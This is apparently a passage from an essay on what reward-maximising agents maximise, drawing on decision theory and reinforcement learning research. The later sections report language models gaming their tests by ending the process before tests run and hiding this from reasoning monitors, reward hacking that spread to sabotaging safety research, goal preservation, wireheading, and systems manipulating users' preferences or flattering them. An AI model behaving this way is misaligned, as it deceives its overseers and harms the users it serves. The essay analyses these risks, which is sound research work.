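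Separate normalisation keeps more information, but it also sets an exchange rate that depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose eight of a model's sixteen answers to a question are correct, and one of the correct answers is too long. In a plain sum, this answer and a short wrong answer each score 1, the first for correctness and the second for brevity. After separate normalisation, the long correct answer has an advantage of about −2.9 and a short wrong one about −0.7. Training therefore discourages the correct answer more, because being too long is much rarer in this group than being wrong. In the desert, dividing by standard deviations likewise makes a unit of water worth about 10 units of food without the poisonous berries and about 18 with them, so the top score again moves from the fruit to the spring.

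Designers can weight the normalised rewards, but Liu and colleagues found that the weights often failed to set the model's priorities. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They suggest that the model pursues brevity first, whatever the weights, because brevity is much easier to learn than correctness. Designers can therefore use a weight to express how much they would give up for brevity without controlling how quickly the model learns to be brief.

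They had more success by changing what earned a reward, so that a short answer counted only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
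| GDPO, brevity counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Liu and colleagues say this rule forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2, so every correct answer does rank above every wrong one. But the rule still trades correctness for brevity, at a rate set by the designer's choice of 1 and 2. Before normalisation, a model that always gives long correct answers averages 1, and so does a model that always gives short answers and gets half of them wrong.

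## What does an agent maximise when its goals change?

A forager that values water more in the dry season can keep the same reward function all year, because the reward for a drink can depend on the forager's thirst. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a similar case in which someone prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring a tub on Friday, the person should ask for chocolate, because they want to enjoy their ice cream throughout the week and only the flavour they enjoy most changes.

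An agent can also come to care about different things. Pettigrew spent over a decade wondering whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. When an agent's goals change like this, its reward could represent its current goals, its later goals, or some mixture of the two.

### Moods and convictions

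Mathematically, the state in reinforcement learning can include anything that affects the reward, whether it is inside or outside the agent's head. Juechems and Summerfield doubted that reinforcement learning could treat moods and moral attitudes as part of the environment, as it treats hunger, but exam nerves fit this treatment well. A nervous student enjoys a hamburger less than usual, so it makes sense to wait until after the exam to eat one.

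Treating goals as part of the state works less well for a vegetarian's convictions. Suppose eating meat earns a reward of 5 for someone with no moral objection to it and −5 for someone who objects, and a pill would remove the objection. If the reward function treats the objection as part of the state, a vegetarian who maximises reward should take the pill and order the hamburger. Most vegetarians would refuse, because they object to killing animals, not to the discomfort of objecting. A designer could add a penalty for taking the pill, but would then be deciding that the present conviction should prevail.

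Pettigrew considers whether people whose values change keep a more general wish throughout, which is to have whatever they want at the time. His main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values fairly well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but it would probably make her value conformity more, until the job suited her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If she cares only about having what she wants at the time, she should join the police. By the same reasoning, she should accept any change of values, however drastic, that would make them easier to satisfy.

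This approach also undervalues long projects. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Chinara, would spend years wanting to have finished a novel and stop caring about it once she had. She would never have the finished novel while she wanted it, so adding up the moments gives her no reason to write it, even though writing it seems quite reasonable.

A fixed reward function can nevertheless describe any of these choices once someone has decided which goals count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves this for finite lifetimes. Suppose someone scores every possible history, including the history of the agent's goals, and the state records everything that has happened. Then a reward given only at the last step, equal to the history's score, makes the same policies best as the scoring does. The reward function therefore can't be used to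 decide which goals should count, because someone has to decide that before writing it.

### Appetites that change at once

Even when the state includes an animal's needs, the animal would have to learn by trial and error what to do in each condition. But in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge discusses experiments in which animals sought out salt water they had previously disliked the first time they were short of salt, before they had any chance to learn this.

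Millidge proposes that the brain learns separate values for several basic rewards and combines them according to current needs. Suppose that, with its existing habits, the forager would get 6 portions of food and 1 of water if it turned east at a fork, and 2 of food and 4 of water if it turned west. When a portion of water is worth as much as a portion of food, east scores 7 and west scores 6. If thirst doubles the value of water, east scores 8 and west scores 10, so the forager can change direction without further learning. The scores are correct only if it keeps its old habits after the fork, so turning west improves on those habits but may not be the start of the best plan.

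Millidge takes such adjustments as proof that an intelligent agent can let a simple control system change its values. But an animal whose reward already depends on hunger hasn't changed its goals when it gets hungry, which weakens this evidence. It may accept hunger calmly and still resist a change in what it cares about. Millidge also suspects that many people would, if they could, remove the mechanism that makes their pleasures fade.

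### One choice judged by two goals

Suppose a solitary forager cares only about food and water. If it joins a colony, it will come to care only about guarding the colony's young, and it will eat badly.

| Option | Value by its present goal | Value by the goal it would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alone | 5 | 0 |
| Join the colony | 0 | 10 |

The forager should stay according to its present goal, but join according to the goal it would acquire. Joining also has the higher total when the two values are added, at 10 compared with 5 for staying.

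But the new goal's unit is as arbitrary as the units for food and water were. Dividing the last column by ten wouldn't change what an agent with that goal chooses, but the sum would then favour staying, by 5 to 1. A verdict based on either column alone doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on comparing numbers across columns.

The choice of zero can also matter, although it made no difference when the forager weighed two goals it already had. Suppose the forager scores each option by the goal it would have afterwards, which gives 5 for staying and 10 for joining. Subtracting 6 from both numbers in the last column again leaves the new goal's ranking unchanged, but joining now scores only 4, so staying scores higher. Joining still has the higher sum, 4 against −1, because the sum includes the new goal's score for both options, so the subtraction lowers both totals equally. Pettigrew makes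 the general point that an agent needs a common zero as well as a common unit when its choice affects which goals it will have.

### Protecting present goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals from change. In one of his examples, someone alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books it used to collect, which would be a disaster by its original goal. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and the solitary forager has the same kind of reason to avoid the colony.

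Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges its whole future by its present goal, which maximisation alone doesn't require. An agent that judges each moment by its goal at that moment has a reason to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. Omohundro's conclusion therefore applies to only some maximisers.

Pursuing a goal can even require giving it up. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing even after he came to hate it.

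Changing goals can also cause losses like those in a money pump. Suppose the forager swaps three portions of food for two of water, then acquires a stronger liking for food and swaps the water for 2.75 portions. It has lost a quarter of a portion of food, although each swap suited its goal at the time. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes someone irrational. Two foragers with different goals could each make one of these swaps with the same trader, and neither would have made a mistake. Whether the single forager has made a mistake depends on how closely its earlier and later selves should coordinate.

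The case for maximising present goals is stronger when they are convictions. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would readily abandon it for whatever was easier to get. But he worries that relying only on present values would make people parochial, since they could never have reason to outgrow those values.

### Judging by later goals

There is good reason to listen to a later self, because it may know more and has to live with the results. But some choices cause the later self to approve of them. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waited three months, the risk would be gone. If she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for the healthy child she could have had, but that is a poor reason not to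 wait.

An agent whose goals depend on its choice may also regret whichever option it takes. Cheragh, another would-be novelist, knows that writing her book would raise her literary standards above what the book achieves, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. She therefore can't choose by asking which decision she would later be glad of.

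People also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may enjoy reality television but wish they preferred Handel, and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to letting such higher-order preferences settle which preferences to follow. Pettigrew objects that higher-order preferences can change along with the others. A contented childless person may be glad not to want children, then become a parent and be glad to have wanted them. Appealing to preferences about those preferences could start an endless regress. He also questions why higher-order preferences should take priority, since someone who wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

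### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes treating such choices as group decisions by a person's past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a utility to each possible life as a whole, and the person maximises the expected value of a weighted average of these utilities.

Suppose the forager has only a present self and a later self, with weights of *p* and 1 − *p*. If it stays alone, both selves have the present goal and value the outcome at 5, so the average is 5. If it joins the colony, its present self values the outcome at 0 and its later self at 10, so the average is 10(1 − *p*). Joining is better if *p* is less than one half. If the new goal's numbers are ten times smaller, the average for joining can't exceed 1, so staying is better whatever the weights.

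The proposal therefore needs a common scale for the selves. Pettigrew rejects scoring each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, because someone could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures. The poisonous berries caused the same problem for the forager's competing goals.

He also considers looking for something that a change of values doesn't affect, such as Aneri's taste for ice cream. But an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream also includes her career, which she now values differently. The most that stays constant is how much better chocolate makes her life than vanilla would, which gives her old and new values a common unit but not a common zero point.

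His solution, *matching intervals*, compares changes in value between selves with differences in value within one self. Suppose that under the forager's old goal, a solitary life of feasting was worth 8, its ordinary solitary life 5, and joining the colony 0. After joining, the forager judges that life in the colony has gained as much value as the old gap between feasting and joining, which is 8. It also judges that its ordinary solitary life has lost as much value as the old gap between that life and joining, which is 5. On the old scale, joining is therefore worth 8 under the new goal, and staying is worth 0. The average for joining is 8(1 − *p*), so the forager should join if *p* is less than 3/8.

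The method works if the forager's two judgements are about something real. Pettigrew thinks they are, because he regards the strength of a desire as a psychological quantity that affects hope, disappointment and willingness to take risks. Following Harsanyi, he gives the example of someone who risks their life to escape a despotic government and get a university education. The judgements are harder to justify if utilities merely summarise choices, because a solitary forager and a colony guard could each choose consistently without their choices showing whose desires were stronger.

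### Unknown selves and disputed weights

The forager also has to make these comparisons before it joins, when it has never had the new goal. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make such comparisons for experiences that would change them deeply. Pettigrew's example is comparing losing his job as he is now with seeing his child lose a job after he has become a parent. He isn't sure he could imagine the second well enough to say which was worse, and Paul thinks he couldn't. She suggests that people in this position might choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like.

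Paul's objection concerns what a person can know. A forager that could foresee every detail of both lives would still need to decide how much each self counts. Pettigrew holds that rationality leaves this decision largely open, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. He gives more weight to selves whose values and memories resemble the present self's, and he thinks past selves can have a claim if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short essay on becoming a parent, likewise describes an obligation to take the values of past and future selves into account, but allows the present self a little extra weight.

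Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this gives people little practical guidance. In one example, Fernando can make a binding choice to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity. He wants to do so now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives extra weight to his present self, he should bind himself. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. With the same weights, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems reasonable to give more weight to the generous self. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that by adding moral considerations to the weights, but the choice then depends on those considerations, and the theory supplies only the form of the calculation.

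### When a machine can change a person's goals

These questions become practical when one agent serves another and can influence what it wants. Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that act for people whose goals change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Each step has these rewards:

| Action | Judged by Bob as he is | Judged by Bob as a believer |
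|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system judges each step by the goals Bob has when it acts. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns a total reward of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at first, then 100 twice, for a total of 100. The system therefore gets the most reward by converting him, although he strongly objects at the start.

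The result depends on how the two Bobs' rewards are scaled relative to each other. If the believer's rewards were ten times smaller, three steps of conspiracy theories would earn −80. Each later step would earn only 10, the same as leaving him alone, so the system would never make up for the first loss. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. They also point out that asking each Bob for numbers may not help. If the present Bob exaggerated his objection to prevent his conversion, the believer could exaggerate his enthusiasm in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

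Planning less far ahead helps in this example, because over two steps conspiracy theories earn 0 and leaving Bob alone earns 20. But it makes other problems worse. A system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which attracts users now but makes them distrust its recommendations later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to account for this delayed harm.

### Eight ways to choose whose goals count

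Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose goals count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's goals at each step | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's goals at the end | Ignores every objection the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's goals at the start | Can lock those goals in, or make the later person miserable |
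| Natural shifts | The goals the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their goals, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The goals at each step, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the system able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present goals, looking one step ahead | Limits the system's abilities and still allows clickbait |
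| Privileged reward | One set of goals that someone picks as correct | Requires a contested choice, and can still push the person away from those goals |
| ParetoUD | Every set of goals the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Some existing systems resemble the first two objectives. When a recommender system learns from clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, including any changes the system has caused. Companies train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles final reward because the person judges the answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since flattery can influence the judgement that determines the reward.

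Whether it is safer to use a person's initial goals depends on what those goals are. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system has a reason to keep him believing them. It would try to convert him again if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them without it.

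Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, avoids comparing selves. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of goals the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, it selects a Pareto optimal one. Dividing one self's numbers by ten can't affect the result, because the test compares each self's numbers only with that self's other numbers. But the test gives each self a veto. The more the possible selves disagree, the less the system may do, and in Bob's case it has to leave him alone.

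Another option is to let people revise the reward as their lives change, instead of fixing it in advance. This is useful for a household robot whose owners have a baby or become ill, but it doesn't solve the problem when the robot influences the revisions. Carroll and colleagues point out that regular retraining may not help Bob, because once he believes conspiracy theories he may ask for more of them.

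A better formula may not help either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's example, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana. A rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs a further view about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

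## What exactly is maximised, and is there a maximum?

Suppose the forager has a perfect common scale, with settled exchange rates between food, water and safety and between its present and later selves. It could still raise the number on the scale without getting what the number is supposed to measure. The number may also have no maximum.

### Turning up the signal

Klopf excluded one trivial way of raising μ, which is to turn excitatory synapses up and inhibitory ones off. Suppose a neuron has an excitatory synapse with a weight of 1 and an inhibitory one with a weight of −2, and each receives signals at a rate of 10. The weighted total is −10. Changing the weights to 5 and 0 raises the total to 50, although nothing has improved for the animal. Klopf ruled this out because only a neuron that varies when it fires can learn or help the animal survive.

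Klopf kept maximising μ as the neuron's stated goal but used the learning rule to block the easiest way of doing so. The rule can strengthen a synapse but can't weaken an inhibitory one. It also stops a synapse from both causing the firing and supplying the feedback, since otherwise an input could reinforce itself just by repeating. Klopf accepted that these restrictions generally prevent the neuron from reaching the maximum.

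An agent that can plan may find shortcuts to reward that no learning rule blocks. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains through implanted wires. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) argued that an ideal reward-maximiser with a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its observations, would use the box to show itself the highest reward, whatever was happening outside.

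In the desert, the box could be a leaf that numbs thirst. Suppose chewing it gives a reward of 10 a day and drinking gives 2, but a forager that only chews dies after three days. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, chewing is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 and a long life of drinking is worth 20, so the forager chews and dies. With a factor of 0.95, chewing is worth about 28.5 and drinking 40, so it drinks. If the forager could survive on the leaf, it would chew at any discount factor, because chewing gives more reward each day.

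The Markov reward theorem doesn't exclude such an agent. If the goal ranks histories of the agent's own observations and actions, a perfect illusion of a spring gives the same history as a real spring, so the two rank equally. The goal could instead rank what a designer observes, and Bowling and colleagues note that the designer may observe more than the agent does. The leaf may then no longer fool anyone, but the forager can earn reward by fooling the designer.

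*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It may change the function that calculates the reward, or it may corrupt the information that goes into the function. To discourage the first, a designer can have the agent judge possible futures by its present reward function. A forager that values water then has no reason to rewire itself to value sand. But it may still chew the leaf that numbs its thirst, because a function that takes the sensation of thirst as its input scores numbness highly. To discourage this too, the designer has to make the reward depend on what the agent believes about the water in its body.

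Both remedies have drawbacks. Judging by the present function gives the agent the same reason to protect its goals that Omohundro described, and makes mistakes in those goals harder to correct. Rewarding beliefs about water requires the agent to have such beliefs and someone to identify them inside the agent. Klopf's neuron has only its voltage, so neither requirement applies to it.

### Does a system shaped by reward seek reward?

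In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) questioned whether trained agents would care about reward at all. In the usual training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a forager has always earned reward by walking to springs, training has strengthened its tendency to do that. It has never chewed the leaf, so training has not strengthened a tendency to chew it. The forager may even avoid the leaf if it can foresee that chewing would leave it with less water.

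This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training method alone that an agent will wirehead. The reply doesn't apply to an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest, since that agent is built to seek reward. The reply also depends on the agent's history, because a forager that tries the leaf once, by accident or out of curiosity, gets a large reward, and training then strengthens its tendency to chew.

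Experiments with language models have shown how easily this happens. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training to write programs. The model earned reward when its program passed a set of tests, and it learned to get the reward by ending the process before the tests had run. When the researchers penalised it for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned not to mention them but often kept cheating.

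A model that cheats in this way has learned to satisfy the test without doing the task, but this may not show that it wants reward, because a habit of ending the process early would look the same. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly elsewhere, such as by sabotaging safety research. A model whose training instructions said that cheating was acceptable still cheated, but misbehaved much less in other settings. The two models were rewarded for the same behaviour but developed different dispositions, which supports Turner's view that reward doesn't determine what a system pursues.

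A designer can therefore put food and water on one scale during training without giving the trained agent that scale. The agent may have learned separate habits of eating and drinking, with no definite exchange rate between them. Klopf's neuron is closer to Turner's account than to Ring and Orseau's, since it never predicts μ and only strengthens synapses that were active before a rise in voltage.

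### A wine that always improves

Even if the forager wants the real thing and its scale measures it correctly, a problem remains. The philosopher John Pollock raised it in 1983, in a puzzle that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A good wine normally improves for some years and then goes off, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. Pollock asked when its owner should drink it.

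Suppose the wine is worth *n* if the owner drinks it *n* days from now. If the owner must choose a date today, every date is too early, because the next day would be better. If the owner decides again each morning, waiting always looks better than drinking. A patient maximiser therefore waits for ever and gets nothing, which is worse than opening the bottle tomorrow.

Waiting can also be worse than getting nothing. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven for one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. At the end of the day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. After *n* deals he has suffered *n* days and is owed 2*n*. He accepts every deal, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed keeps growing.

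*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which each choice in a series is better than the last, but the choice that the series approaches is worth much less than those leading up to it. In the wine example, the successive plans are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the plan of always waiting is worth 0.

Adding up infinitely many rewards can fail in the same way. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a series of bets on when a fair coin will first land tails:

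| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain | Expected gain from all bets so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 | $1.75 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 | $1.875 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 | $1.9375 |

Each bet is favourable, and the total expected gain from the first n bets approaches $2 as n grows. But someone who takes all of them is certain to lose $1. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, they win $9 on the second bet and lose $10 on the third. An agent that judges each reward separately and adds the results can therefore be wrong about the total, even though every reward is in dollars.

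### Discounting and averages

The standard fixes in reinforcement learning change how the agent adds up rewards over time. The bounded column in this table replaces *n* with *n*/(*n* + 1), which never reaches 1.

| When the owner drinks | Plain total | Discounted at 0.9 a day | Long-run average | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 9 days | 9 | 3.49 | 0 | 0.90 |
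| After 10 days | 10 | 3.49 | 0 | 0.91 |
| After 100 days | 100 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With discounting, the best time to drink this wine is after 9 or 10 days, which are equally good. But that date depends on how impatient the owner is, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it would be 99 or 100 days. An owner who sees no reason to value a pleasure less because it comes later has to pretend to be impatient to get an answer.

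The repair also works only if the wine improves slowly enough. Like the fruit that doubled in value each day, a wine can improve fast enough to outpace any given discount factor. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) makes this explicit by stating its version of the puzzle in values that already include any discount for delay. A designer can guarantee finite returns by also capping the reward for each step, which excludes EverBetter Wine by stipulation. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, rewards of at most 10 per step can't add up to more than 100.

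Maximising the long-run average reward avoids favouring the present. It correctly ranks two portions a day above one, although both totals are infinite. But rewards received for only a finite time don't affect the average over an endless life, so opening a single bottle on any date scores the same as never opening it. A forager that starved for a thousand days and then ate two portions a day would score the same as one that ate two portions a day from the start.

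The average may not have a maximum either. Suppose the owner gets a new bottle after finishing each one, and a bottle is worth *n*² after *n* days. Drinking a bottle every 10 days brings 100 each time, or 10 a day, and drinking one every 100 days brings 100 a day. A longer interval always gives a higher average, so there is again no best interval.

### Being ahead in the end

Bowling and colleagues use a rule that favours a policy if its running total is ahead from some step onwards. This rule keeps more information than the average does. It ranks two portions a day above one because the running total is higher at every step. It also takes account of the thousand days of starvation, since the forager that ate throughout stays 2,000 portions ahead.

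Applied to the wine, the rule ranks eleven days above ten, and any date above never. These rankings seem right, but they leave the owner without a best plan. The Markov reward theorem concerns how preferences rank policies and doesn't guarantee that the ranking has a top. An agent can therefore satisfy all five axioms without having a highest value to reach.

The rule has a cost of its own, which is that the order of rewards can matter even without discounting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these two sequences:

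- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

From the second step onwards, the top sequence is one unit ahead, so the rule ranks it higher. Both sequences contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. If rearranging rewards makes no difference, the two are equally good. But the top sequence is at least as good at every step and better at one, which is a strong reason to call it better. No theory can satisfy both principles here. Giving up the rearrangement principle seems harmless for a single forager, since it lives through its days in order. It is harder to accept if the numbers are the welfare of different people, who have no natural order.

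### A ceiling on utility

These puzzles can arise even when utility has an upper limit. Drives measured from set points have a known ceiling, as do the bounded values in the table. But the bounded wine still has no best date, because its value gets closer to 1 each day without ever reaching it. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* gives a version without any waiting. A powerful being asks you to name a number *r* greater than 0 and gives you 1 − *r* units of utility. Whatever number you name, half of it would have been better. The being also compensates you for any effort in choosing, so the extra time needed to write a smaller number doesn't justify naming a larger one.

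There is no best option because the supply of options is endless. A ceiling on utility helps a little, because the chooser can get close to it. Someone who waits 99 days for the bounded wine can gain less than 0.01 by waiting longer. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that when utility has a least upper bound, a chooser can follow the vague advice to pick a large number. When it has none, even this advice fails, because no number is large compared with what is still available.

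Arntzenius and colleagues also object to requiring a ceiling. In their example, Methuselah would rather have any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, than a dollar for certain, provided the extra life is long enough. If the dollar is worth 1 unit and the chance is one in a million, the extra years must be worth more than a million units. If the chance is one in a billion, they must be worth more than a billion. No ceiling fits his preferences, though they seem coherent. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on such preferences part of a "craven line of retreat".

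Someone else may refuse to give up a dollar for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any lifespan, and that seems coherent too. Whether utility has a ceiling then depends on what the agent wants, so a designer who imposes one to make the mathematics work is changing the goal.

### Binding oneself in advance

An owner who keeps postponing could instead commit to a date by giving the bottle to a friend with strict instructions to open it after 1,000 days. The wine will then be worth 1,000 when the owner drinks it. Committing to 1,001 days would have been better, so there is still no maximum, but a commitment does prevent the worst result, which is getting nothing.

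The history-dependent rule that protected the forager from money pumps is no substitute, because it only rules out choosing something worse than an option already turned down. An owner who waits never does this, since each morning's bottle is better than the one they turned down the day before.

Arntzenius and colleagues developed their account of binding through a puzzle about Eve and Satan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the outcomes. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit, and each piece is worth its share. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking the first ten pieces is worth about 0.999, and taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9. Utility never exceeds 1 in this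 example, so putting an upper bound on utility would not give Eve a best option.

Eve does better to take any particular piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she can take one more and still keep Eden. If she takes infinitely many, she has already lost Eden, and taking one more does no further harm. When she has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think it is easy to see why taking every piece is a mistake. She should compare complete sets, and many are better than the whole apple. When she decides piece by piece and can't bind herself, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, provided she is certain that no choice will influence later ones.

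They defend this conclusion by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't stop the others from accepting, so refusing piece 37 would only leave Eve with less apple. The comparison is persuasive if Eve's later selves are as independent of her as strangers, but most people can influence their later choices at least a little, by forming a habit or making a promise.

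On this view, Eve's failure lies in her circumstances, because she lacks an ability that would have saved her. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and thinks we should reject it, for reasons similar to those he gives against earlier defences of decision theories that appeal to random choices. He says "binding" could mean either an extra option that takes the agent straight to the result of a plan or the willpower to carry the plan out. Willpower doesn't help a strict maximiser, since a plan to refuse the next piece is a plan to act against the theory. Eve therefore needs something outside her ordinary choices, like the friend who keeps the bottle.

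The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if Eve had an independent chance of just one in ten million of accepting each later piece, she would almost certainly accept infinitely many and lose Eden. In the wine case, unreliability helps. An owner who always means to wait but has a 1% chance each day of opening the bottle by mistake will drink it after 100 days on average, and so does much better than a perfect maximiser, who never drinks it.

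### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often look for an option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Byron explains in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon thought real people lack the time and ability to rate every possible outcome on one numerical scale. Simon's agent only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then picks an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If the agent has to search for options one at a time, it stops at the first one that is good enough.

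This would often spare the forager from having to set an exchange rate between food and water. Suppose it is satisfied with two portions of food and one of water. It can accept a site that offers (3, 1) or one that offers (2, 4) without deciding how much food a portion of water is worth. But if one site offers (5, 0) and another (1, 3), neither is satisfactory, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose. Simon's rule also doesn't take probabilities into account, so a one-in-a-million risk of going hungry rules out a site just as certain hunger would.

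The wine's owner could decide that a value of 100 is enough and drink the bottle when it reaches that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the owner might still never drink it. If drinking today is good enough, then so is waiting, because it keeps an even better bottle within reach. A satisficer may therefore postpone for ever without making an unsatisfactory choice. Applying the test to whole strategies rules this out, since "never drink" brings nothing and so isn't satisfactory. But the owner then has to follow the chosen strategy even when waiting one more day would be better, which is the difficulty that binding was supposed to solve.

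Philosophers object more generally that satisficing allows people to choose what they know to be worse. Byron imagines having a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and preferring the Zinfandel. Michael Slote holds that choosing the Shiraz can still be rational if it is satisfactory. But if the preference already accounts for every reason, including price and the wish for a change, it is hard to see what reason remains for choosing the Shiraz. Dreier (2009), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, argues that rational satisficing risks making no sense, because we can't say what is good for an agent independently of what the agent should aim at.

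Byron suggests that Slote could treat rationality as a set of duties, which people can meet without doing the best they can, much as morality doesn't require heroism. That could make the position consistent, but someone who prefers the Zinfandel still seems to have no reason to leave it. Simon's motive, that stopping a search early saves time and effort, is easier to accept. A maximiser who takes those savings into account would often stop early too.

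The objection no longer counts against satisficing when there is no best option. Every date for drinking EverBetter Wine is worse than some later date, so the owner must choose a date known to be worse than another. Meacham therefore restricts satisficing to such cases. If one or more options have the highest expected utility, the agent must choose one of them. Otherwise, for some large *n*, it may choose any option within 1/10ⁿ of a unit of the least upper bound or, if there is no upper bound, any option worth at least 10ⁿ units. With *n* = 3, the agent may drink the wine after 1,000 days or more but may not choose the Shiraz.

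This is probably the least demanding repair, but its threshold is an arbitrary number of arbitrary units. Multiplying all the owner's utilities by ten leaves every preference unchanged, yet the wine would then reach 1,000 units after only 100 days. A threshold has meaning only if the owner can say what counts as enough without using the number, for example a wine good enough for a daughter's wedding.

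Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not use a threshold. Suppose God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, and the person's utility grows in proportion to its length. Arntzenius and colleagues think decision theory can only rank the choices: two years is better than one, and three is better still. They give up the demand that decision theory tell people what to do, but the theory never recommends a worse option over a better one.

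### Seeking without reaching

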